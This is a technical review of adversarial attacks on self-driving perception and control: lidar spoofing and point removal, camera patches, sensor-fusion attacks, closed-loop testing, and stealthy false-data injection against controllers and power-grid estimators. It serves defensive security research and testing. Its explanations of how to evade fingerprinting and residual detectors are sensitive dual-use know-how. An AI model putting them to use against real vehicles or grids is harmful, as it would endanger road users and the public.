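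The required size of the pattern is less clear. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed one can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, however, a small patch with a plain repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance (7.1 m instead of 7 m), and only a more elaborate structure worked. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a textured covering that hides an object from stereo cameras by making its estimated depth merge with the background, tested in simulation and on real stereo images.

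### Why a lidar accepts a false return

A lidar calculates distance as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time of its laser pulse. An echo from 20 m takes 133 billionths of a second. If a pulse from another source arrives after 67 billionths, the lidar records a surface at 10 m. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that any light arriving while the receiver is active looks to the lidar like a legitimate echo.

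An injection attack adds false points that form an object. In the earliest version, from 2015, the attacker relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it. A relayed pulse always arrives late, so the false object could never be closer than the attacker. But older lidars fire in a fixed sequence, and an attacker who learns it can send a pulse ahead of time and place false points at almost any distance.

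Attackers could add only about 10 false points to a lidar scan in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000, spread over 15° of the view, so attackers also had to exploit the detector. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tried plain spoofing against the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. When that was not enough, it searched for point patterns that would make the model err, and succeeded about 75% of the time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) exploited the detector's need to accept sparse clusters as cars, since distant or half-hidden cars return few points.

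Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, showed that such tricks are unnecessary against one older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. In stationary tests at 2 to 10 m, they injected 6,131 to 6,575 points indoors, covering about 82°, and up to 7,950 outdoors, covering 101°, which is enough to form the shape of a whole car or person. The shape was slightly unsteady, with points misplaced by about 10 cm within one scan and 35 cm from one scan to the next. A defence that assumes attackers can add only a few hundred points no longer works for this sensor.

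### Removing a real object

Removal attacks make real points disappear. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo from each pulse, and the driving software then discards points very close to the sensor, typically within a metre, because they are unreliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited both steps by sending strong false echoes that seemed to come from inside that zone. The lidar dropped the weaker genuine echoes and the software dropped the false ones, which could hide a pedestrian in a gap 45° wide. In a physical test with a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate.

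This attack requires the attacker to predict the lidar's timing, but Sato and colleagues' nine-lidar study introduced one that does not. The attacker fires pulses more frequently than the lidar does, so some false light arrives during every measurement. The lidar then records each genuine point at a random distance, and the detector can no longer find the object's shape. The method displaced more than 5,000 points in a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars.

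### What newer lidars changed

Manufacturers added two features to newer lidars to stop neighbouring units from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse leaves. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and rejects echoes whose gap does not match. Sato and colleagues measured how many false points they could inject into seven commercial lidars.

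| Lidar (year) | Protection | False points | Horizontal angle | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 82.7° | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | None, but lasers fire in pairs | 9,711 | 73.2° | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing | 28 | 0.72° | No |
| Intel L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | 81.7° | No |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | 103.4° | No |
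| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Fingerprinting | 113 | 70° | No |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 34.2° | No |

The last column undermines much of the earlier injection research, which assumed that an attacker could place points at will and tested this only on the VLP-16, if at all. The Horizon's 19,182 points show that random timing does not always keep false light out. Random timing scatters the false points, which stops an attacker from forming the shape of a car, but it offers little protection against removal attacks, which need only scattered points.

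Fingerprinting did better at first, letting only 2.1% of the false points into the XT32. Then in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that a sufficiently rapid stream of pulses will contain the right gap between pulses by chance. They could sustain that rate only over the part of the scan that contained the object. In stationary tests, they removed 96% of the points from a 20° wide region on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinted model, the Hesai AT128. When they widened the region to 60°, the figure for the XT32 fell to 38%, so fingerprinting still limits how much an attacker can hide at once.

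Manufacturers could make the fingerprints more complex, but extra pulses either raise the laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, or shorten the range if the power stays the same. The October 2026 chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* combines two kinds of fingerprint and changes its random settings for every shot. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that prevention matters because the point cloud holds almost nothing from which to rebuild the scene once random false returns have replaced the real ones.

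### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Most of these measurements used a stationary lidar a few metres away. The 2025 study also tested the attack on a private road, where a person drove a car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the laser equipment. Against the Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. At 60 km/h, a car that takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28 m to stop. In a separate low-speed test with an older lidar, a self-driving test vehicle ran into an inflatable car.

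The result for the fingerprinted AT128 is weaker than it first appears. Sato and colleagues report that at 60 km/h the attack succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 m, 87% at 30 to 40 m and 50% at 20 to 30 m. Without any attack, the same detector missed the pedestrian about 47% of the time at 30 to 40 m and 51% at 20 to 30 m. If "success" means a missed pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference at 20 to 30 m. Its effect is clear at longer distances, especially beyond 50 m, where the detector never missed without it. Sato and colleagues also acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have protections that the open-source software in these tests lacks.

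Lidar attacks can also falsify a car's estimate of its own position. Many self-driving vehicles locate themselves by sliding the current point cloud over a map until the two fit. On a road beside a long smooth wall, the wall fixes the car's sideways position, but only a few poles or corners fix its position along the road. If those features all lie in one direction from the car, a single laser can corrupt the lidar's readings of all of them, and the estimated position can then shift along the road. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) worked out where this happens along a route and tested the attack on real ground vehicles. Position errors exceeded 4.2 m, more than a lane's width, for all three localization algorithms they tried. On a local road, an error of 0.29 m is enough for a car to touch the lane line.

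The systems attacked in that test used only lidar, with no satellite receiver or inertial unit to check its readings against. A March 2026 successor, *D-SLAMSpoof*, extends the attack to places with many distinctive features, but the attacker must know the lidar's scan pattern, so randomised timing may limit the attack.

### Radar, ultrasound and satellite positioning

Radar, ultrasound and satellite receivers also tend to accept any signal of the expected form. An ultrasonic parking sensor times a sound echo travelling at about 340 m/s, so a false chirp that arrives 6 ms after the sensor sends its own makes it report an obstacle 1 m away. Car radars usually send a sweep of frequencies and compare the echo with it to get distance and speed, so a forger has to imitate the sweep closely. In satellite positioning, adding 100 billionths of a second to one signal's measured travel time adds 30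 m to the measured distance to that satellite. Researchers have published attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors, but only satellite spoofing has often been documented outside laboratories. Attackers can also use a type of signal the sensor was not built to receive. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference that disturbs a lidar's internal circuits, which filtering out stray light would not stop.

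### When two sensors fail together

According to Guesmi and Shafique's *Navigating Threats* (2024), cars combine sensors on the assumption that at least one will give reliable information at any moment. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases, but if one cause deceives both, the figure can be as high as 1%. A printed pattern changes colour but hardly affects the distances a lidar measures, and a laser aimed at a lidar does not change the camera image, so an attacker would have to use both at once to deceive both sensors. A solid object of the right shape, however, alters both the camera image and the lidar points. Gupta and Passerone cite a 2021 study that used 3D-printed objects to attack both sensors in this way.

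A second lidar is a poor substitute for a different kind of sensor. Sato and colleagues note that lidars interfere with each other where their views overlap, so usually only one covers each part of the scene. An attacker may then need to deceive only that lidar.

Even different kinds of sensor may fail to correct each other, because they measure different things. A camera can detect a car's direction but is poor at judging its distance. The two-dimensional box around the car in the image therefore corresponds to a long pyramid of space, called a frustum. In the frustum attack that Gupta and Passerone describe, the attacker places false lidar points inside this pyramid at the wrong distance. The points agree with the camera image, so the fusion software detects no contradiction. The attack's developers tested it on five models that fuse camera and lidar data.

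The rule for combining the sensors also affects which attacks succeed. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a real object is harder, but a false object in one sensor is enough to stop the car. Requiring both sensors to agree filters out many false objects but lets an attacker hide a real one by deceiving only one sensor. Learned fusion models have no explicit rule, so only testing can show how much they depend on each sensor. Cao and colleagues simulated their removal attack on three camera-lidar models. Obstacle detection fell by between 43% and 76%, even though the camera data was unchanged and still showed the obstacle.

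## Testing whether a perception error changes what the vehicle does

When an attack makes a detector miss an obstacle, the car may still stop in time, because a tracker, a planner and a brake controller process the detector's output before the car acts. Component-level success is how often an attack makes the model's own output wrong, while system-level success is how often it makes the whole vehicle do something unsafe. Calculating system-level success from component-level success requires knowing how the rest of the control loop works.

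Most researchers have measured only the perception error, not whether it changes what the vehicle does. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks that ended in a failure of the vehicle itself, and kept 21 papers out of 9,748. They also filtered by publication venue, so 21 is probably an undercount. Eighteen papers concern cars and three concern drones. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and only one paper reported crashes into pedestrians.

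### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how published attacks on stop-sign detection affect a full driving system. They printed the altered signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the car's stop-sign detections to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and ordinary steering and speed controllers.

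The five pairings of attack and detector had an average component-level success rate of about 45%, and the best reached 71%. The car never crossed the stop line in ten runs per pairing at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

The reason is the distance at which the attacks worked. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 m to stop. One of the patches hid the sign well beyond 20 m, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake. Hiding the sign only at 5 m would be too late to matter, because the car has to start braking about 15 m away.

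The 71% figure also overstates the patch's effect. In these tests, the YOLOv2 detector could not find even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 m, so the attack scored 100% or nearly 100% at distances where the detector would have missed the sign anyway. The detector's average miss rate for the ordinary sign over the same nine ranges was 66%, so the patch added about five percentage points.

The absence of violations also depends on the simulation's assumption that detections are lost independently from frame to frame. One common tracker setting drops an object after six misses in a row. If a detector misses 9.6% of frames at random, the chance that it misses a given six in a row is less than one in a million. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle could cause all six misses together.

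How hard the car brakes also affects whether an attack succeeds. From 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 m, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m, so it has to detect the sign from much farther away, where the patches work better. With the gentler braking, one of the published attacks did cause violations, in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

### Attacks designed around the whole car

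Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the stretch of road that determines whether the car stops, from where the detector first finds the sign to where the car must brake. They also accounted for how large the sign looks to the camera during a real approach. The table shows component-level success before and after the redesign, and the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign. Before the redesign, the car never ran the sign in any of the cases listed.

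| Attack and detector | Success over all distances | Success in the deciding stretch | Violations after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, counting only the six combinations in which the car always stopped without an attack. Reaching 10% at 25 mph required an extra adjustment to the patch, because the ordinary redesign produced no violations at that speed. At lower speeds, the stretch of road that determines whether the car stops is closer to the sign, so the sign looks bigger and is harder to hide.

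A tester who looked only at average success over all distances would have seen a seemingly modest rise in the last row, from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the change determined whether the car always stopped or never stopped.

The finding that published attacks do not change the car's behavior applies to stop signs. When Wang and colleagues tested an existing adversarial T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from detection, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after they redesigned the shirt. Their comparison includes no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the adversarial shirt may not have caused all the collisions in that 47%.

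### Four cars that anyone can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) described the "spatial memorization" feature of commercial sign recognition, mentioned earlier, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four cars, drawn from a list of five recent models that includes the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, past altered signs on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. To protect the manufacturers, they do not say which car gave which result. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

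Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car doing both, giving five functions to attack. Testing three published hiding attacks, each prepared on two substitute models, against these functions gave 30 combinations. The car displayed the right sign on all three runs in 28 combinations, while the stop sign stayed hidden on all three runs in the other two. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

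Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and no attack worked on its speed-limit function. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while one of the two successes came from a method with a published rate of 18.9%. Transfer rates measured on research models therefore predicted poorly whether an attack would work on these cars.

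To find out why so many attacks failed, the team showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. These three cars use spatial memorization, which means they store a detected sign and its location until they have passed it.

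### What a stored detection does to the odds

Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and stores the sign after a single detection. A hiding attack has to work all 20 times, so one that works with 90% probability each time succeeds on about 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An appearing attack has to work only once, so even one that works with 10% probability each time succeeds on about 88% of approaches (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

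If the success rate varies with distance, the chance that a hiding attack succeeds is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ,

where *p*ᵢ is its success rate at chance *i* and *m* is the number of chances. For an appearing attack with rates *q*ᵢ it is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₘ).

If a vehicle stores its detections, a hiding attack fails when there is even one stretch of the approach where it doesn't work. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but with stored detections, a hiding attack with this pattern always fails and an appearing attack always succeeds.

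They applied formulas of this kind to published attacks, using their own measurements of printed signs and assuming full knowledge of the model. For three hiding attacks with average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48%, the formulas gave 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. For the appearing attack that used the same method as the 87% hiding attack, they gave 87.6%. On unfamiliar models, that method's figures fell to 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. All of these are calculations, not counts of cars that displayed the wrong sign.

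In practice, the 20 chances are not independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 share one outcome, the hiding attack succeeds on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. If the frames instead form four independent blocks of five, with one outcome per block, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.9⁴ = 66% of approaches and the appearing attack on 34%. With only frame-by-frame data, the hiding attack's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 90%, even assuming that success in one frame never makes success in the next less likely.

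A stored detection may therefore protect against hiding attacks much less than the simple calculation suggests, and appearing attacks may be less dangerous than it suggests. Four hundred frames from one video of one sign are also closer to one test than to 400, so it is more useful to count whole approaches to a sign and record whether each ends with the right sign stored.

A slower car also has more chances to detect a sign. If storing a sign takes one second, a car covering the last 50 m has about 22 chances at 5 mph and about three at 35 mph. A hiding attack must work every time, so if it has a 90% success rate at each independent chance, it would succeed on 9% of approaches at the lower speed and 71% at the higher. The car park's speed limit may therefore have made the four cars look safer than they would be on a road.

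Wang and colleagues suggest that memorization may be a major reason why the attacks failed. Their tests support this only weakly, because the only car fooled by an attack has such a memory, and the only car without one resisted all six attacks tried on it. The attacks may instead have failed because patterns made for research models do not fool most manufacturers' models, with or without a memory. Four cars are too few to tell which explanation is right.

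### When the car can react to the false scene

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let the vehicle act on the false information and observed what happened. Tests of a sign display cannot show this because the display does not control steering or braking.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested two simple simulated controllers, one for emergency braking and one for adaptive cruise control, with the kinds of error that lidar attacks cause. On a motorway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the controller's input for more than 0.4 s. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 s late. A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the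 obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 s. The controller did not check that an object persisted before braking.

When a detection flickered between present and absent, the car alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs. Overestimating the distance to the obstacle by 20% delayed braking on the motorway by about half a second.

These percentages assume that an error has already happened, because the researchers inserted it after the perception model. To estimate the risk from an actual attacker, multiply the 27.3% by the chance that the attacker could make the perception model miss the vehicle ahead for that long.

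Cars that pool their sensor data can suffer similar effects. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack first on recorded drives, where the victim car could not react, and then in a simulator, where it could. In the simulator, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads, slowing the car by an average of 11.7 km/h. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, it delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst of these, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The attack did not delay braking in the other six cases, which the recorded drives could not have shown.

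### End-to-end agents

*AD²* tested two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop on a simulated 1,130 m route. It attacked only their cameras, not lidar or other sensors. The attacks used blur of the kind sound can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that suggest nonexistent objects.

The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, for example, and 0.7 for running a red light). With blur in every frame, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights, and its score fell from 100 to 0.13. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only one frame in eleven, about twice a second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36.

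Many of the other results are harder to interpret. Strong interference in every frame left Transfuser stuck after about 3 m, while the same interference in every fourth frame gave a perfect score. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the attacked settings but lower without an attack, because its normal caution made it run out of time. With one route and one reported result per setting, differences of this size could be due to chance. The collapse under continuous blur is more convincing because it happened to both agents, and both did steadily better as the blur became less frequent.

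The score also gives similar values to outcomes that a risk assessor would treat as very different. The Transfuser run that ended after 3 m with no infractions scored 0.26, and the run with 11 collisions scored 0.13.

Interfuser's performance dropped less overall, which *AD²* attributes to a safety controller that limits the agent's commands. In normal conditions, the same controller made Interfuser drive too slowly to finish the route.

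*AD²* also proposes a small detector that looks for inconsistencies across overlapping views from three cameras and two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, taking 0.16 ms for each. Those examples came from a new route but contained the same three attacks as the training data, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch a different attack. Two general anomaly detectors that had not been trained on the attacks caught the blur but missed every image with the digital ghost objects. The tests also did not include an adaptive attack or connect the detector to the car's controls, so they do not show that an alarm would have prevented any of the 11 collisions.

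### Small cars and a stolen route

Experiments on small physical cars fill part of the gap between simulations and road tests. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran each attack ten times on small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 m/s. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. Projecting false lane lines shifted the steering command by an average of 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale. Altering the command after the model had produced it caused a shift of 0.72.

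One attack used the car's processor to calculate its changes to the image. It shifted steering by 0.42, but it also made each frame take about 35 times as long to process, so some of the effect may have come from the delay rather than the altered image. The experiment measured steering but not whether the car left the track, so it is evidence about an intermediate step between the altered image and the car's path. In most of these attacks, the intruder already has access to the car's software.

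An attack can succeed completely without causing a crash or even an odd manoeuvre. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who drives ahead of the victim with a display on the rear of the vehicle. The attacker uses feedback to control the victim, watching how it responds and changing the displayed pattern to correct that response. The attack brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes for each of two end-to-end agents. Success fell as routes grew longer, from 25 of 26 runs with one junction to 20 of 26 with three.

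A test that counted only collisions would have missed nearly all of the attack's effect. The diverted car ran no red lights and braked hard less often than it did on the same roads without an attack, but it failed to make a second stop at two of five stop signs. In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's model or a similar one, although patterns also transferred to two related models on four routes. In the physical version, a phone on the back of one small car changed the steering of the car behind it by an average of 20.5° to the left and 13.1° to the right on one track. The car behind was driving straight ahead with no destination, so the experiment confirms that the attack can change steering, but not that it can divert a car along a whole route.

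### A procedure for testing the whole loop

The steps below use the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, which needs 21 m to stop, and a pedestrian in its path.

1. Fix the scenario and the unsafe outcome before the first run. Record the speed, road, light, traffic and position of the false input. For a hiding attack, the outcome might be contact with the pedestrian. For an appearing attack, it might be a rear-end collision with a car following close behind.

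2. Model the vehicle, including its reaction delay, braking and camera position, and work out where the outcome is decided. Here an error has to last until the pedestrian is less than 21 m away. Repeat the calculation for a wet road and for gentle braking, since a weaker brake moves the decision farther out.

3. Run the full pipeline in closed loop, with the product's real tracker, memory, planner, controller and safety checks. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that supports this with software alone, with the car's computing hardware connected to a simulator, and with a real vehicle connected to one. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applied the same image disturbances to a model, to connected hardware and to a car on a public road, which lets an engineer see at which stage an error grows or disappears. Attack tests on a moving car belong on a closed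 track, with a soft dummy as the pedestrian.

4. Measure the outcome that matters and log the model's output next to it. For the pedestrian that means contact, impact speed and the smallest time to collision. A taxi operator should add whether the car arrived at the right place. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed patches mainly caused frontal collisions, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at zero. A test of lane-keeping alone would have passed those planners.

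5. Repeat the runs, with and without the attack, and count each complete approach as one trial. Vary the starting position and the light. Include runs with a harmless pattern of the same size, since any large unfamiliar object might disturb the model. Nguyen and colleagues used normal driving within each run, separate runs without an attack, and sham attacks that went through the same procedure but changed nothing. The unattacked runs are essential with an unreliable driver: in *ReasonBreak* (2026), one model often left the road with no attack at all. Decide in advance what to do with invalid runs, too. Some of the failed diversions in Sun and colleagues' study were crashes of the simulator software, which reveal nothing about the car's resistance. And report the number of runs, because ten without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four.

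## False measurements that a feedback controller cannot tell from true ones

Many of the attacks described so far leave traces, such as a ghost car that jumps between frames or a pedestrian who vanishes in the middle of the road. A detector can look for such traces by predicting each measurement from the previous one and raising an alarm when the difference between the measurement and its prediction, called the residual, is too large. A stealthy attack supplies false data that look statistically like normal operation, so the residual stays as small as usual while the plant, the physical system being controlled, enters a dangerous state. Whether such an attack is possible depends largely on how the plant behaves without control.

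### A false offset that follows the plant's own equation

Let *x*(*t*) be the plant's distance from its target at step *t*, and *u*(*t*) the controller's command. A very simple plant follows the equation

*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*).

The number *a* describes how an error changes without control. The error grows if *a* is above 1, as when a pole balanced on end starts to tip, and fades if *a* is below 1, as when a warm room cools to the outside temperature.

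Suppose an attacker intercepts the measurement and reports *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *s*(*t*), where the offset *s* obeys *s*(*t*+1) = *a*·*s*(*t*). Then

*y*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*) − *a*·*s*(*t*) = *a*·*y*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*).

The reported values satisfy the plant's normal equation exactly. Only the first report is off, by *s*(0), and the attacker can make that offset smaller than the sensor's ordinary noise.

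The table shows an example with *a* = 1.1, *b* = 1 and a first offset of 1 cm. The controller commands *u* = −0.6·*y*, which in normal operation halves any error at each step.

| Step | Reported position (cm) | True position (cm) | Size of residual (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 117 | 0 |

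An unstable plant drifts away from its target when left alone, and its error grows as *a*ᵗ. The controller does almost nothing to correct the drift, because the reported measurements show the plant resting at its target. After 50 steps, or 2.5 s in a loop that runs 20 times a second, the true error has passed 1.1 m.

With *a* = 0.9, the same offset shrinks to 0.05 mm after 50 steps. The attacker can sustain it by adding a small amount *c* at every step, but each addition shows up in the residual. The offset then levels off at *c*/(1 − *a*). A stable plant therefore limits the error, but if the detector tolerates a residual of 1 cm, the error can still reach 10 cm when *a* = 0.9 and 1 m when *a* = 0.99. At *a* = 1, it grows by 1 cm per step without limit.

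### Stealth against every possible detector

An attack may fool one detector but not another. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) separates attacks that are stealthy against a particular detector from attacks that no detection scheme can expose. Most earlier definitions of stealth assumed a certain type of detector.

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) defines stealth relative to all possible detectors. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector raises an alarm more often under attack than in normal operation. It is ε-stealthy if no detector's alarm rate under attack exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. With ε = 0.02, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm at most 7% of the time under attack, so the operator learns very little from an alarm. The limit must hold however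 long the detector collects data.

The proof that an attack meets this definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal measurements never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.0004 for ε = 0.02.

The results cover nonlinear plants and controllers that work from camera images, including end-to-end neural networks. Against a camera-based controller, the attacker supplies the image that the camera would have taken if the plant were at *x* − *s*. For a lane-keeping car, that is roughly the real image shifted sideways.

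Khazraei and colleagues consider two attackers, both of whom know the plant's equations. One also has a running estimate of the plant's true state, and can come arbitrarily close to strict stealth if the estimate is accurate enough and the first offset is small enough. The other has to calculate the offsets in advance from the equations alone. In a nonlinear plant, these precalculated offsets work less well the farther the plant moves from its normal operating point, so doing more damage means accepting a higher risk of detection. In a linear plant, having the estimate makes no difference, because the rule *s*(*t*+1) = *a*·*s*(*t*) does not involve *x*. Neither attacker needs to know the perception model or the noise statistics.

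Open-loop instability, a tendency to diverge without control, makes the system more vulnerable. The faster the plant diverges, the sooner the offset becomes dangerous and the less time everything else has to look normal.

The other is fast convergence under control, which is awkward because control engineers work hard to achieve it. It makes no difference in the linear example, where the reports fit the equation whatever the controller does. But in a nonlinear plant, subtracting the offset leaves a small mismatch at each step. A controller that converges quickly removes the effects of these mismatches, as it would those of any small disturbance, so the reported path stays close to a normal one.

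Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory in two simulations. One was of an inverted pendulum with a learned controller that used camera images and the angular velocity. The first offset was 0.001 radians, which, under the pendulum's equations, grows by about 3.6% every hundredth of a second and reaches one radian in about two seconds. The attack drove the rod into the unsafe region, and the residual looked the same as it did without an attack, as long as the attacker's estimate of the state was good.

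The other simulation was of a car keeping its lane at 25 m/s. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it. The car left the middle of the road, but its dynamics are much gentler than the pendulum's because a heading error makes it drift sideways at a constant rate instead of an accelerating one. The attack started from a false heading of 0.001 radians, which gives a drift of 2.5 cm per second. At that rate, a car with 0.85 m to spare on each side would take about 34 s to reach the lane line.

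The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. They also assume that the perception model's error stays within a known bound. A large error weakens the guarantee that an attack will go undetected, but it also makes the car drive worse in normal use.

### What the attacker has to control

The attacker has to falsify every measurement that would reveal the offset, which for the simulated car meant both the camera images and the heading sensor's readings. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing could produce the required images, so they expect an attacker to compromise the camera's firmware, its driver software or its connection to the controller. A passer-by with a printed sign therefore could not carry out the attack, but an intruder on the vehicle's network might.

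One uncompromised sensor can be enough to expose the attack. If a second sensor reports the true *x*, its reading differs from the falsified one by exactly *s*(*t*). If that sensor is accurate enough to support an alarm at a difference of 15 cm, the alarm in the example with *a* = 1.1 sounds at step 29, when the true error is about 16 cm. An attacker who knows about the alarm could hold the offset just below 15 cm, so the extra sensor limits the error but doesn't eliminate it.

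The extra sensor has to measure something that the offset changes. A speedometer, for example, would not reveal a slow sideways drift. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a matrix to list which sensors an attacker can falsify, and treats "all of them" as the conservative assumption. A designer can find out which sensor is most worth protecting by repeating the analysis with each one removed from the list in turn. The later section on cross-checking explains how to build the comparison into an alarm.

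### False data in a power grid

Grid operators use software to calculate the voltages across the network that best fit the available meter readings, a process called state estimation. They use the result to plan generation and check for overloaded lines. To pass as true, false meter readings have to be consistent with each other, whereas the false reports in the example above had to be consistent over time.

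*GenAI-FDIA* (2026) sets out the simplified linear version, in which the readings are *z* = *H*·*x* plus noise. Here *x* is the state of the grid, and the matrix *H* depends on its layout and lines. If *x̂* is the estimated state, the residual is *z* − *H*·*x̂*. An attacker who adds *H*·*δ* to the readings moves the estimate to *x̂* + *δ*, and the residual becomes

(*z* + *H*·*δ*) − *H*·(*x̂* + *δ*) = *z* − *H*·*x̂*,

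which is the same as before. Suppose one meter should read *x* and another 2*x*. Raising their readings by 0.1 and 0.2 looks like a real change of 0.1 in *x*, while raising only one of them creates a visible disagreement. This is a false data injection attack, and its classical form requires the attacker to know *H*.

Newer attacks instead use historical data to learn how readings relate to each other. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, November 2026) tested one on a simulated grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The grid had sensors at 87 buses. Its demand followed a year of real hourly data from a US grid operator, divided among the buses using synthetic profiles. The attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors.

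Averaged over these four cases, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time, even though their training data included labelled examples of it. It evaded the usual residual test 83% of the time. The learned detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to 22% of total demand. If the overestimates and underestimates cancel across the grid, the estimate places about 11% of the load at the wrong buses. That could mislead an operator, but these percentages don't measure overloaded lines or blackouts.

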